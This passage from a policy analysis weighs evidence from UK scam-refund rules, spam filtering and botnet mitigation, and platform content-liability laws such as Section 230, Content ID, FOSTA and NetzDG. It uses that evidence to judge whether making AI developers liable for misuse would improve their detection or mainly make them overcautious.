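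Comparing losses before and after the rule cannot show how much of the fall it caused. Losses at the 14 largest banking groups had already dropped from £389 million in 2022 to £341 million in 2023. Plenitude Consulting's *Final APP Scam Performance Data Released by PSR* (2026) reports losses of £145 million for the first half of 2024, down 18 percent, also before refunds became compulsory. Some of that drop may reflect firms preparing for the rule, and some may be an earlier trend continuing. Frontier Economics argues that the rule may have achieved more than the firm's own estimate suggests, because online payments and AI tools would otherwise have pushed fraud up. These data are not enough to measure either effect.

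Differences between firms are stronger evidence. The five firms that had received the most scam money per pound of payments cut that rate by 52 to 94 percent. At the five that had received the least, the rate changed by no more than 23 percent, and at some it didn't fall. Outgoing scams followed a similar pattern. Part of this could be because firms with unusually high fraud in one year tend to improve the next year anyway. But the worst firms had received at least 25 times as much scam money per pound as the best, too large a gap for one bad year to explain.

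The fall in incoming scams was also widespread. Measured by value, the rate fell at nine of the 11 firms in the code and at all eight of the other firms with usable data. These firms had paid almost nothing towards such losses before. The result supports making a wrongdoer's service provider pay, although the sending firm must tell the receiving firm about a reported scam within two hours, and AI developers get no such notice.

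### Costs and displaced fraud

Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention, claims and paperwork. Frontier Economics subtracted this from the £73 million fall in losses to get a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. The cost figures are rough because they rely on firms' own estimates and on guesses about how much of the spending the rule caused.

Two effects outside the main estimate could also change the net benefit. If scams that were reported late fell as much as the others, the benefit would rise by £18 million. But scams that sent money abroad, which the rule doesn't cover, cost consumers £39 million more per year in 2025 than in 2023. If the rule caused all of that increase, the final figure would be between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. Frontier Economics still considers a gain more likely. Its calculation leaves out the distress that victims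 avoided and the inconvenience to honest customers.

Refunds cost the industry no more in total than before. Firms refunded 65 percent of losses, up from 54 percent, but there was less fraud to refund, and these two changes, each worth about £39 million, cancelled out. The rule raised the industry's share of losses only modestly. Its larger effect was to make the firms holding fraudsters' accounts pay part of the refunds.

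### Delays, market exits and careless customers

Frontier Economics heard many accounts of firms interrupting genuine payments. One firm said it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before". Another worried about businesses that could not pay their staff on time. Some firms also blocked or limited payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, much as an AI developer might refuse a whole category of requests. But the financial ombudsman received relatively few complaints about delays, and one firm said it stopped fewer genuine payments as its controls improved.

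No firm supplied comparable figures on false positives, so nobody can tell whether detection across the market became more accurate or only more cautious. This is the largest gap in the British evidence, because critics of AI liability mainly predict that it would make developers too cautious.

Critics of the refund rule also predicted that it would drive firms out of business. The PSR says there is no evidence of market exits, but the evaluation it commissioned mentions one. Tred, a small financial technology company, left the payments market in early 2025 and gave the rule as a major reason. The number of insolvencies among payment firms stayed stable. For most firms, refund costs fell or rose by less than 0.5 percent of revenue, although at one they rose by 2.6 percent. The burden is heaviest for small and growing companies, and a similar rule for AI developers would probably burden start-ups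 most.

Frontier Economics found no evidence that the rule had made customers stop checking whom they were paying, as some banks had feared it would. Firms rejected about 3 percent of claims by value for lack of caution, and the share of claims from repeat victims had been rising since before the rule. But the rejection rate is a poor measure of carelessness, because most large firms hardly ever rejected claims on this ground, and one said that the threshold for gross negligence was too high. Only 24 percent of consumers knew about the rule in January 2025, so customers could still become less careful as awareness spreads.

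False claims are also a risk. Suspected cases rose from about 1,500 to 2,600 a quarter, though larger firms outside the old code accounted for the entire increase. Firms rejected only 0.5 percent of claims by value as false, but they admit that false claims are hard to disprove in the time allowed.

### Why the loss figures disagree

UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade association, disputes the evaluation's conclusion that fraud fell. It objects that the method misses scams that take a long time to surface, particularly investment and romance fraud. By its own figures, losses rose 19 percent in 2025, to £576 million. In the first half of 2026 they reached £316 million, up 22 percent on a year earlier, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

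Much of the disagreement comes from how each side dates a scam. Suppose a man pays into a fake investment in March 2024 and discovers the fraud in September 2025. UK Finance counts his loss when his bank closes the claim, probably in late 2025. Frontier Economics would assign it to March 2024 but leave it out of its main estimate because he took more than six months to report it.

| Measure of losses | Periods compared | Change |
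|---|---|---|
| Frontier Economics, by date of payment | Apr–Dec 2023 and Oct 2024–Sep 2025 | −21% |
| Frontier Economics, by date of claim | Second halves of 2023 and 2025 | +20% |
| UK Finance, by date the claim closed | 2024 and 2025 | +19% |
| UK Finance, by date the claim closed | First halves of 2025 and 2026 | +22% |

The second row shows that the two organisations' underlying data largely agree. When Frontier Economics arranged its data by date of claim and estimated the last three months, losses rose by almost as much as in UK Finance's figures.

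UK Finance is right that the six-month limit leaves out slow scams, but it leaves them out of both periods, so it would distort the comparison only if their share of the total had grown. Victims reported about 80 percent of 2023 losses within six months. That proportion would have had to drop to about 63 percent after the rule to explain the whole 21 percent fall. This would be a large change in a short time, although UK Finance says that investment and romance scams are increasing significantly.

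Frontier Economics' explanation is incomplete too. It attributes much of the gap to investment scams from before October 2024 that victims reported late. Yet UK Finance's figures for comparable payments, excluding investment scams, still rose by 21 percent between the second half of 2023 and the second half of 2025. Other scams that unfold slowly could explain some of this rise. Fraud could also have increased again during 2025, which a 12-month average would partly hide.

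The PSR's refund data, which cover only payments made after the rule began, also point to rising losses. Firms refunded £72.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, the most in any quarter so far, according to the PSR (2026). They had accepted more claims in the third quarter of 2025, so the record came from larger refunds. The average refund was about £1,240, compared with £1,050 over the rule's first 18 months. That fits UK Finance's point about slow scams, which tend to be expensive.

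The figures are consistent with a real fall in quickly reported scams during the rule's first year, followed by rising losses. They don't show whether losses would have been higher without the rule. Scams from before October 2024 become a less plausible explanation for the increase as time passes.

The two sides also calculate their refund rates differently. The PSR's 88 percent covers only claims that firms accepted as refundable. Frontier Economics' 65 percent also includes claims that firms rejected and, at some firms, scams outside the rule. Its rates for individual firms ranged from 21 to 94 percent, partly because firms record claims differently and partly because they interpret the exceptions differently. The PSR planned a formal consultation for December 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026), and has said it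 will propose ways to make refunds more consistent.

### Sharing losses with platforms and phone companies

Banks complain that they pay for scams that begin elsewhere. About two-thirds start on technology platforms, according to Computer Weekly's *UK Finance ‘shocked but not surprised’ by rise in fraud* (2026). A social network can remove a fake advertisement before thousands of people see it, while a bank has to stop the victims' payments one by one. The network may therefore be the least-cost avoider for many scams, but it does not have to refund British victims. In its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), UK Finance asks the communications regulator, Ofcom, to impose tougher fraud-prevention duties, with the strongest on the largest platforms. The PSR plans to publish data on which platforms fraudsters use. This would put pressure on those companies' reputations, but banks would still bear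 the losses.

Other governments have gone further, though they generally make platforms or phone companies pay only if they fail in a duty. In November 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and national governments agreed on the main terms of a new EU Payment Services Regulation. Under those terms, a bank must refund a customer deceived by a fraudster impersonating the bank, if the customer reports the fraud to the police and the bank. The bank can then recover the money from an online platform that knew about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it. This gives platforms a reason to act on reports, but much less reason to look for scams that nobody has reported.

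Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, which took effect in December 2024, sets the order in which companies are liable for a customer's loss. The bank pays the whole loss if it failed in a listed duty, such as sending customers immediate alerts about payments. If the bank met its duties but a phone company failed in one of its own, such as filtering scam text messages, the phone company pays. If both complied, the customer bears the loss. The framework covers only phishing, in which a fraudster uses a fake website or app to steal login details and then makes the payment himself, so it would not help a customer whom a fraudster had persuaded to make the transfer.

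Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which became law in February 2025, is broader. It allows the government to require banks, phone companies and digital platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams. These duties apply to an industry only after the government designates it. Fines can exceed A$50 million. Victims can seek compensation from any company whose breach contributed to their loss, but refunds are not automatic.

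## How spam filtering grew without a duty to compensate victims

Mailbox providers such as Google and Microsoft filter out most spam, although American law has never made them compensate anyone for a message that gets through. This complicates the case for AI liability by showing that an intermediary can build good detection without paying for victims' losses. But mailbox providers serve the people spammers target, who can switch to another provider. The operators of the networks that spam comes from have much less reason to stop it, and they have done much worse at stopping it.

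### What spam costs a mailbox provider

Spam takes up space on the provider's own equipment. Suppose a provider receives a billion spam messages a day, each 10 kilobytes long. Storing them for a month would take 300 terabytes. The provider can avoid much of this storage by checking the IP address (the numerical internet address) of any computer that tries to deliver mail, and refusing known spammers before the message arrives.

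Annoyed users are a bigger threat. Someone who finds 50 advertisements for pills in her inbox every morning can open an account elsewhere, and the provider loses the income she brought. She may also leave if the filter keeps hiding messages from her employer. Because both kinds of error hurt the same customer, the provider has a reason to reduce both, whereas liability would make an AI developer pay victims only for the misuse it fails to catch.

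Suppose, for illustration, that deleting a spam message takes one cent's worth of a user's time and missing a genuine message costs her $1. The filter should then hide a message only if it is at least 99 percent likely to be spam. A provider that bears a tenth of each cost, because she might leave, would choose the same threshold, since a tenth of a cent and ten cents are in the same ratio. It might still spend too little on accuracy, but a large provider can spread the expense over more users. For a provider with 100 million users, a $10 million improvement costs 10 cents per user.

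Users also help train the filter, much as cardholders' disputes help train a bank's scoring system. Each time a user reports spam or moves a message out of the spam folder, the filter gets a labeled example.

Spam remained expensive despite the filters. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that it cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, about 100 times the $200 million or so that spammers and the merchants they advertised earned worldwide. Rao and Reiley add that the costs would have been much higher without private spending on anti-spam technology.

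Spammers can stay in business even if very few people respond, because sending a message costs them almost nothing. *Economics and Internet Security* (Moore and Anderson, 2011) describes an experiment in which researchers infiltrated a botnet, a network of infected computers that a criminal controls remotely. The researchers counted 28 sales from 350 million messages advertising medicines.

### What American law required

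The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 regulates senders of commercial email. They may not disguise where a message came from or use a deceptive subject line, and they must include a postal address and a working way to unsubscribe. A company that merely carries or stores messages automatically does not count as a sender.

The Act doesn't oblige mailbox providers to filter spam or internet providers to disconnect spammers. Recipients cannot sue spammers under it, though internet providers harmed by spam can. The Act also leaves providers free to refuse mail under their own policies. An earlier law, the Communications Decency Act of 1996, protects them when they block objectionable material in good faith. Providers therefore faced little legal risk from filtering too little or too much.

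### From complaint to blocklist

The people who receive spam are seldom customers of the network that sent it, so a careless network could ignore their complaints. Blocklists discourage this. They are shared lists of IP addresses that have sent spam, and mailbox providers consult them when deciding whose mail to refuse.

The process begins when a user reports a message, or when a message reaches a spam trap, an email address that nobody has ever used for real email. The blocklist's operator or the mailbox provider traces the message to an IP address and often passes the complaint to the network responsible. If the spam continues, the operator lists the IP address, and every mailbox provider that uses the list starts rejecting mail from it. If the network still does nothing, some operators extend the listing to neighbouring IP addresses.

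Blocklists work partly because they hurt honest customers, who can pressure a careless hosting company in a way that spam recipients cannot. Suppose a dentist rents space on the same server as a spammer. When the server's address is blocklisted, her appointment reminders stop arriving, so she complains to the hosting company and threatens to move. The company closes the spammer's account and asks the blocklist's operator to remove the address. The operator checks that the spam has stopped before agreeing, though some listings expire on their own after a quiet period. Nobody pays the dentist for the missed appointments, even though she did nothing wrong.

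For a long time, mailbox providers could judge a sender only by its IP address, because anyone could write any name in the "from" line. Three sender authentication standards changed this. The first, SPF, lets the owner of a domain (such as a bank's web address) publish a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. The second, DKIM, has the sending server add a cryptographic signature that the recipient's provider can check. The third, DMARC, ties these checks to the name in the "from" line and lets the owner ask providers to reject messages that fail.

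Authentication lets a provider keep a record for each domain and treat new ones with suspicion. It doesn't show that a sender is honest, because a spammer can authenticate his own domain. Since 2024, Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders to authenticate their mail and keep spam complaints below 0.3 percent. A company that sends marketing emails now has a reputation to protect, and that reputation stays with its domain even if it changes servers.

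### Infected computers and the providers that connect them

Most spam in the 2000s came from home and office computers that criminals had infected without their owners' knowledge. The owners' internet providers could have warned them or cut them off. *The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation* (van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues, 2010) measured how well the providers did, using a spam trap that received 63 billion messages from 138 million IP addresses between 2005 and 2008. It matched the addresses to 200 large providers in 40 countries.

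Ten providers accounted for about 30 percent of the addresses, and 50 accounted for more than half. Among providers of similar size, the number of infected machines often differed a hundredfold. It differed at least tenfold even within the United States and within Germany, where competing providers faced the same laws. Revenue per customer made no difference, and large providers did slightly better for their size than small ones. The Internet Governance Project's *New OECD study on role of ISPs in fighting infected machines* (2010), which summarises a later version of the research, adds that providers' performance stayed quite stable while the attacks changed rapidly.

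IP addresses are an imperfect measure of infected computers, because several machines can share one address and one machine can use several. Van Eeten and colleagues found the same patterns when they used daily averages and the volume of spam instead. Their results strongly suggest that many providers could have done far better. The results are less informative about government policy. Providers in countries that had joined an international agreement against spam had 12 percent fewer infections on average, but the relationship reversed in one of the statistical models.

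Most providers that learned of an infected customer did nothing, according to Moore and Anderson. The infection mainly harmed other people, while a warning led the customer to phone for help, which cost the provider money. One provider with more than four million customers told van Eeten and colleagues that it contacted about 1,000 of them a month. If only 1 percent of its customers had infected machines, it contacted about one in 40 of those customers each month.

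Blocklists can make it cheaper for a provider to warn infected customers than to ignore them. Suppose a provider has 1,000 infected customers and each support call costs it $10. Warning them all costs $10,000 if each one calls once. If the provider ignores them, is blocklisted, and gets calls from 5,000 customers about rejected mail, those calls cost it $50,000. But a provider that expects to stay off the blocklists saves money by not warning anyone.

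Some providers took the cheaper precaution of blocking customers' computers from sending mail directly to other networks. In several cases spam fell but returned to its old level within about a month, because the infected machines had started sending it through the provider's own mail servers.

### Lichtman and Posner's case for liability

In *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable* (2004), the law professors Lichtman and Posner argued that internet providers should bear some responsibility for malicious code that their subscribers create or spread. They left open whether the rule should be negligence or strict liability. They reasoned, much as Arnold does about AI, that the wrongdoers are hard to find and usually cannot pay, while providers control the gateway through which the code spreads.

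*Internet Security without Law* (Dourado, 2012) lists four conditions that favour liability in Lichtman and Posner's analysis: the wrongdoers are beyond the law's reach, the parties cannot easily settle by contract who should pay, somebody else can prevent the harm, and that party would otherwise do too much of the activity that causes it. The first three fit AI misuse well, at least when the developer runs the model itself. Lichtman and Posner put less weight on the fourth because internet access also benefits people other than the subscriber.

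Lichtman and Posner expected critics to say that liable providers would drop risky customers. EFF, a digital rights group, later endorsed a reply along these lines by Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, who predicted that providers would lock down the internet at the expense of subscribers' privacy and freedom. Lichtman and Posner compare the problem to restaurants, which bring customers to neighbouring shops, though nobody suggests that a city should stop enforcing its health code to keep them open. They would keep the liability and use a tax break or other subsidy to keep subscribers online. Such a subsidy might preserve the number of subscribers, but it wouldn't change how a company treats a particular suspicious request, an objection Ramakrishnan raises to similar proposals for AI.

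Another objection is that people would stop protecting their own computers if providers had to pay. Lichtman and Posner answer that pedestrians can also avoid accidents, yet drivers are still liable for careless driving. Courts can reduce a pedestrian's compensation if the pedestrian was also careless.

Proving the harm is a harder problem. Van Eeten and colleagues note that liability works only if victims can meet the burden of proof, and that leading legal scholars doubted they could. Moore and Anderson describe an alternative in which any provider that does not act promptly when told about an infected machine pays a fixed penalty. Anderson and others proposed this to the European Commission. Victims would not have to prove their losses, and providers would know what they owed. But like the EU's planned rule for online platforms, the penalty would encourage providers to act on reports rather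 than look for problems.

### Private sanctions between networks

Dourado replies that Lichtman and Posner overlooked how networks already punish one another. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks that agree to carry each other's traffic. In a survey of 142,210 agreements to exchange traffic without payment, more than 99.5 percent were informal, so a network can usually end one whenever it wants if its partner tolerates criminals.

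His main example is McColo, a Californian hosting company that served criminal gangs. The journalist Brian Krebs investigated it for four months and took his evidence to its two main internet suppliers in November 2008. One of them cut McColo off within an hour, without a court having to calculate anyone's losses. Because McColo hosted the computers that controlled several botnets, spam worldwide fell by about two-thirds almost at once.

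The McColo case shows that private sanctions can be powerful, but it is weak evidence for Dourado's claim that they kept malicious software close to an efficient level. McColo's suppliers acted only after a journalist had investigated. Some hosting companies also profited from keeping customers despite complaints, because criminals would pay up to ten times the normal price. The sanction is hard to use against a large provider, because disconnecting it would also cut off millions of honest people. The hundredfold differences between similar providers suggest that many faced little pressure of any kind.

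### The banks behind spam-advertised goods

A spammer who sells pills also needs a way to collect money. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues examined nearly a billion web links from spam sent between August and October 2010, and made more than 100 purchases from the sites advertised. The 76 purchases for which they obtained transaction details went through only 13 banks. Three of those banks handled payments for over 95 percent of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

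Spammers could easily replace most of their suppliers other than banks. A new web domain often cost less than a dollar, and thousands of companies offered hosting. But a new bank account for card payments took days or weeks to arrange, and few banks would knowingly accept such customers. The researchers kept buying for another four months and saw only one new bank.

Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American card issuers refuse certain payments to the banks that served spammers. Investigators could make a few undercover purchases to update the list of banks faster than a spammer could open a new account. The study did not test this proposal, but Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) reported that the parent company of one Latvian bank had stopped working with the customer concerned. The article also warned that spammers tend to recover from setbacks and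 that much spam does not sell goods directly.

### Private pressure on AI developers

An AI developer, like the network that sends spam, serves the wrongdoer rather than the victim. The woman who lost $5,000 has no account to close in protest, and the developer's honest customers have little reason to leave because a stranger lost money. They may well leave if the developer wrongly refuses their requests, so competition gives it more reason to avoid false positives than to catch misuse. These incentives are better balanced when the customer is also the victim, as when a thief steals a company's login and runs up a large bill for using a model.

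Other companies could refuse to serve a careless AI developer or host. A cloud company could cut off a start-up that runs models for criminals on rented computers, much as McColo's suppliers cut off McColo. The threat is weaker against a leading developer, which has millions of honest users and may own its data centres. With spam, mailbox providers could also refuse a careless network's mail because each message arrived from an identifiable address. A victim's provider can't block a chatbot's developer in the same way, because a scam message written with the chatbot arrives from the fraudster's own email account or phone.

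Payment firms could similarly drop a host that openly sells a model for fraud, but they have little reason to drop a mainstream developer whose customers are nearly all honest. Cutting off payments to the criminals themselves works best when they need to accept cards, as pill sellers did. Fraudsters paid by bank transfer don't need cards, and Moore points out that most ransomware victims pay in Bitcoin, directly to an address the criminals control. Some other fraudsters who take cryptocurrency hold accounts at exchanges, which could refuse to serve them.

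Companies also exert little pressure when they can't tell which of them will suffer. Moore and Anderson report that websites imitating banks usually disappeared within hours, because each bank pursued the sites that used its name. Websites that recruited people to launder the stolen money lasted two weeks on average. These sites harmed banks too, but no bank could tell which bank would lose money to a particular site, and none pursued them actively. AI developers have even less reason to pursue fraudsters who might use any of several models, because the losses fall on strangers rather than on the developers.

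## Whether liability made content moderation more accurate

Websites that host users' posts have worked under several liability rules at once. For most of YouTube's history, American law let it ignore a libellous video, but it could owe damages for a pirated song. Comparing these rules suggests that liability leads platforms to build accurate detection when the post itself shows whether it breaks the law, and to remove posts on suspicion when the post alone doesn't show this. The American evidence fits this pattern fairly well, and the German evidence fits it less well.

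### CompuServe, Prodigy and Section 230

Before 1996, an American online service could increase its liability by moderating. In *Cubby v. CompuServe*, the plaintiffs sued for defamation over a newsletter on one of CompuServe's forums. CompuServe had hired another company to run the forum and could not read the newsletter before it appeared. The court ruled for CompuServe, finding that it had no more editorial control than "a public library, book store, or newsstand" (quoted by the Digital Media Law Project).

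Its rival Prodigy advertised itself as a family service. Prodigy's software checked every post for offensive language, and its "Board Leaders" could delete posts that broke its guidelines. When anonymous posts accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of criminal fraud, the firm sued Prodigy. Prodigy said its users posted 60,000 messages a day, too many to review by hand. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York trial court held that Prodigy was a publisher anyway. The court reasoned that Prodigy's choice to exercise editorial control had "opened it up to a greater liability than CompuServe".

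Under these two rulings, a service that deleted 90 of every 100 libellous posts could owe damages for the ten it missed, while a service that deleted none would owe nothing. The judge in the Prodigy case responded to the objection that networks would stop moderating by saying that the market would compensate a network for its extra control and the extra legal risk. Some customers might have paid enough, but the ruling still made moderating more expensive than not moderating.

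Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Act to undo the Prodigy ruling, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Liability for Content Hosts*. The agency's *Section 230* (2024) describes the law's two main protections. A service is not treated as the publisher or speaker of what somebody else posts, and it is not liable for removing objectionable material in good faith.

Section 230 removed the legal penalty for reviewing content, but it also protected services that never did so. According to *Section 230 Retrospective* (2022), some supporters believe that responsible moderation would shrink or disappear without it. Large platforms did moderate under its protection. YouTube had banned hate speech by 2006, Facebook by 2012 and Twitter by 2015. However, a Senate investigation concluded in 2017 that the classified advertising site Backpage had knowingly facilitated sex trafficking,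 yet courts consistently held that Section 230 shielded it from victims' lawsuits, as Zeng, Smith and Danaher recount in *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns*. Immunity left each company to follow its own commercial interests, which varied.

### What exposes a platform to liability

Section 230 never covered copyright, and Congress later removed part of its protection for sites involved in sex trafficking. European lawmakers wrote their own rules. The table shows what puts a platform at legal risk under each rule and what the platform has to recognise to avoid that risk.

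| Rule | What exposes the platform | What it has to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Section 230 (US, 1996) | Almost nothing that users post | Nothing |
| Copyright notice-and-takedown (US, 1998) | Leaving a copy online after its owner reports it | A reported copy |
| NetzDG (Germany, 2017) | Systematically failing to remove reported illegal posts on time | Whether a reported post breaks German criminal law |
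| FOSTA (US, 2018) | Knowingly assisting sex trafficking, or running a site to promote prostitution | The circumstances behind an advertisement |
| Article 17 of the Copyright Directive (EU, 2019) | Failing to make best efforts to license works and to block those their owners identify | Copies of identified works |
| Digital Services Act (EU, 2022) | Knowing about illegal content and leaving it online | Whether content is illegal |

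### How Content ID recognises a copy

American copyright law gives platforms a safe harbour if they remove copies that owners report and close the accounts of repeat infringers. They do not have to search for copies themselves. This rule has generated an enormous number of reports. TorrentFreak, a news site that covers online piracy, reports in *A DMCA “Bot War”* that Google Search processed more than five billion removal requests in 2025, compared with 250,000 in a year fifteen years ago. Automated senders can report pages at almost no cost, and many of the reported pages had never been in Google's index.

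YouTube went further than the safe harbour required. In 2007 the media company Viacom sued it for $1 billion over pirated videos. That year YouTube also launched Content ID, which looks for copies before anyone reports them.

A copyright owner gives YouTube a reference file, such as a recording of a song. YouTube turns the file into a fingerprint, a numerical summary of its sound or pictures, and compares it with every new upload. When the system finds a match, it blocks the video, sends the video's advertising revenue to the owner, or only collects viewing figures, depending on what the owner chose in advance. If someone uploads a holiday video with a hit song in the background, the video will probably stay online and the song's owners will receive the advertising money. Google's *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* explains that some uploaders try to avoid a match by changing a song's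 pitch or mirroring the picture. The system has to recognise these altered copies without claiming works that are only similar.

Google's 2018 *Protecting what we love about the internet* put the cost of building Content ID at more than $100 million, including staff and computing. Google now says it has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on all of YouTube's copyright tools. Both amounts are large, but Viacom alone was demanding $1 billion.

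The threat of liability therefore probably helped produce Content ID, but it wasn't the only incentive. Copyright owners chose to take advertising revenue in over 90 percent of claims in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, and by the end of 2024 YouTube had paid them more than $12 billion through the system. A popular infringing video can now earn money for both the owner and YouTube, so both have a reason to keep Content ID working. An AI developer has no comparable way to share revenue with a fraud victim.

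Content ID's task is also easier than that of most misuse classifiers. It compares each upload with a reference copy that the owner supplied in advance, and the two files are usually enough to show whether they contain the same work. The match doesn't depend on who uploaded the copy or why. A fraudster's message has no reference file, and whether it is lawful depends on what the user means to do with it.

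Some copyright disputes do depend on why material was used. American law permits fair use, which can include showing part of a film to criticise it. A critic's clip and a pirate's clip have the same fingerprint, so a match cannot tell them apart. *Internet Safe Harbors and the Transformation of Copyright Law* (2017) suggests that automated enforcement may reduce infringement and make platforms more willing to host some kinds of material, but may also put too great a burden on fair use.

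### How often copyright enforcement goes wrong

YouTube processed 2.5 billion Content ID claims in 2025. Uploaders disputed 0.51 percent of them, or 12.8 million, and won 67 percent of those disputes. Keller (2021), in *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, cited YouTube's first set of dispute figures as proof of overblocking.

The dispute figures don't show how many claims were wrong. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* explains that an uploader also wins when the claimant doesn't respond within 30 days, so some of the 8.7 million victories may have involved valid claims. But many wronged uploaders may never dispute. If 5 percent of all claims were wrong and one wronged uploader in ten objected, the dispute rate would be 0.5 percent, almost exactly what YouTube reports.

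An audit gives better evidence because the auditor knows the right answer in advance. For *Out of Tune?*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert uploaded several thousand videos to YouTube in private mode and recorded which ones Content ID flagged. It flagged 45 percent of the videos that nobody was entitled to claim and missed 45 percent of those it should have caught. The first figure covers only unclaimable videos, which may be a small part of what people upload, so it can't be read as the share of all claims that are wrong.

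Bechtold and his co-authors consider the matching technology advanced and blame most of the errors on the arrangements around it. "Copyright trolls" claim works they have no right to, so the system can recognise a tune correctly and still have the wrong owner on record. YouTube's restrictions on access also leave independent labels with less protection than major ones.

YouTube defends the restrictions by citing abuse of its public web form, which anyone can use to request a removal. Its reviewers thought more than 6 percent of the requests made through the form in 2025 were probably false claims of ownership. TorrentFreak reports that the rate of attempted abuse was over ten times higher than for YouTube's other copyright tools. Uploaders appealed 9.9 percent of web form removals, far more than the share of Content ID claims they disputed. But they may have objected more often because losing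 a video is worse than losing its advertising revenue.

Under Article 17 of the EU's Copyright Directive, a platform is liable for users' infringing uploads unless it has made best efforts to obtain licences and to block works for which owners have supplied the necessary information. It must also remove reported copies quickly and try to prevent them from being uploaded again. Because the duty to block covers specific works, a platform can meet much of it by matching uploads against digital fingerprints of those works. But the directive also requires lawful uses such as quotation and parody to stay online, and a fingerprint match doesn't show whether a use is lawful.

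YouTube had used Content ID for about 14 years when Article 17 took effect in 2021, so its experience is weak evidence of what the directive added. The directive may affect smaller platforms more. EFF warns that compulsory filters would secure YouTube's dominance, because no competitor could afford to build a similar system or pay copyright owners as YouTube does.

### FOSTA and the closure of whole sections

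FOSTA exposed platforms to liability for sex trafficking, which is much harder to recognise than a copied song. An advertisement written by a trafficker for a woman he forces to sell sex can look exactly like one written by a woman working for herself. The law allowed trafficking victims to sue websites that knowingly assisted the crime, and made it a federal offence to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate somebody else's prostitution.

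FOSTA created a risk of lawsuits for sites that kept a trafficker's advertisement, but not for sites that deleted lawful ones in good faith. It left intact the part of Section 230 that protects such removals, as the text in the Congressional Research Service's overview shows.

Congress passed the bill on 21 March 2018. Two days later Craigslist closed its entire American personals section. Advertisements for paid sex had dominated the section, but the closure also shut out people looking for dates. Craigslist did not charge for personal advertisements, so separating the dating advertisements from those for paid sex would have protected little revenue. The closure fits the earlier blocking example, since Craigslist would bear the cost of missed misuse but little of the cost of false positives.

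The Department of Justice seized Backpage on 6 April, five days before FOSTA became law. Prosecutors used existing criminal law, and Section 230 had never blocked federal prosecutions, though critics and supporters often attribute the closure to FOSTA.

Zeng and colleagues studied the two closures together. Both sites closed everywhere at about the same time, so the researchers compared cities where people had used the sites heavily with cities where people had used them less. If the closures had reduced trafficking, reports of it should have fallen further in the heavy-use cities. They found no such effect on trafficking reports, and no effect on prostitution arrests, murders of women or rapes. Goldman (2022), in *More Evidence that FOSTA Benefited No One*, reports estimates of a 2.5 percent fall in trafficking cases and a 5.7 percent rise in prostitution arrests, neither statistically significant.

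A likely explanation is that advertisers moved to other sites. Within a month, those sites had gained almost as many advertisements and visitors as Backpage and Craigslist had lost. Many were outside the United States, where American courts have less power over them.

The evidence on sex workers' safety is mixed. The Lily's *One year ago a bill targeting online sex trafficking took effect* describes research by the economist Scott Cunningham, who found that murders of women fell by 10 to 17 percent in cities where Craigslist introduced an "erotic services" section between 2002 and 2010. This implies that closing such sites could lead to more deaths. Zeng and colleagues found no rise in murders after the 2018 closures, perhaps because advertisers had elsewhere to advertise, which may not have been true when Craigslist first arrived.

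Sex workers reported serious harm. *Erased* (Blunt and Wolf, 2020) reports that affected communities blamed the law for more exposure to violence and for lost income. Less than a week after Backpage closed, almost half of the respondents to a survey cited by The Lily could no longer support themselves. Reason's *Deplatforming Doesn't Make Sex Work Safer* describes a later survey of 440 sex workers, which found that losing the ability to communicate online made their lives worse. Surveys like these can over-represent the people with the most to complain about, and they lack a comparison group. But police records leave out lost income and assaults that victims are afraid to report, so the surveys and the crime figures could both be right.

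None of these studies measured how accurately any platform identified trafficking. Craigslist did not try to identify it, at least in the section it closed.

### NetzDG and reported hate speech

Under Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), platforms faced a similarly difficult question but a different kind of penalty. From January 2018, social networks with more than two million registered users in Germany had to remove clearly illegal posts within 24 hours of a user's report, and the government could fine them up to €50 million. The fines were for systemic failure, so a single wrong decision would not normally lead to one. The money went to the state rather than to victims. The EU's Digital Services Act has since replaced most of the law.

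Platforms added buttons for reporting illegal posts and began publishing reports on their removals twice a year. When someone reported a post, the company typically checked it against its own guidelines first and deleted it worldwide if it broke them. Reviewers considered German law only if the post passed that check, and they blocked the post in Germany if it was illegal there. A company could therefore avoid many difficult legal judgements by enforcing its own, broader rules.

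*The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) examined 811,332 tweets from 2016 to 2019 that contained the German word for "refugee". It used Google software to score each tweet from 0 to 1, roughly the fraction of readers who would find it toxic. It then compared users whose earlier tweets had been especially toxic with all other users, before and after the law.

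Toxicity fell by 19 percent of the average score among the quarter of users who had been most toxic. That is about the difference between a tweet that calls refugees "scum" who must leave Germany and one that says only that these refugees should leave. Toxicity fell by 5 percent among followers of the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD). The smaller figure may be more reliable, because people chosen for unusually toxic tweets in one period will tend to post milder ones later, whatever the law does. Choosing people by party avoids that problem.

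The researchers could collect only tweets that were still online, so their results don't separate Twitter's deletion of hateful tweets from any decline in users writing them.

Jiménez Durán and colleagues also looked for effects on violence, using records of 10,080 attacks and other incidents against refugees. After the law took effect, these incidents fell by an extra 1 percent in places where the number of AfD Facebook followers per person was one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) higher. The effect was twice as large for incidents with several perpetrators as for those with one, and surveys showed no improvement in attitudes to refugees. They conclude that the law probably made attacks harder to organise without changing attitudes.

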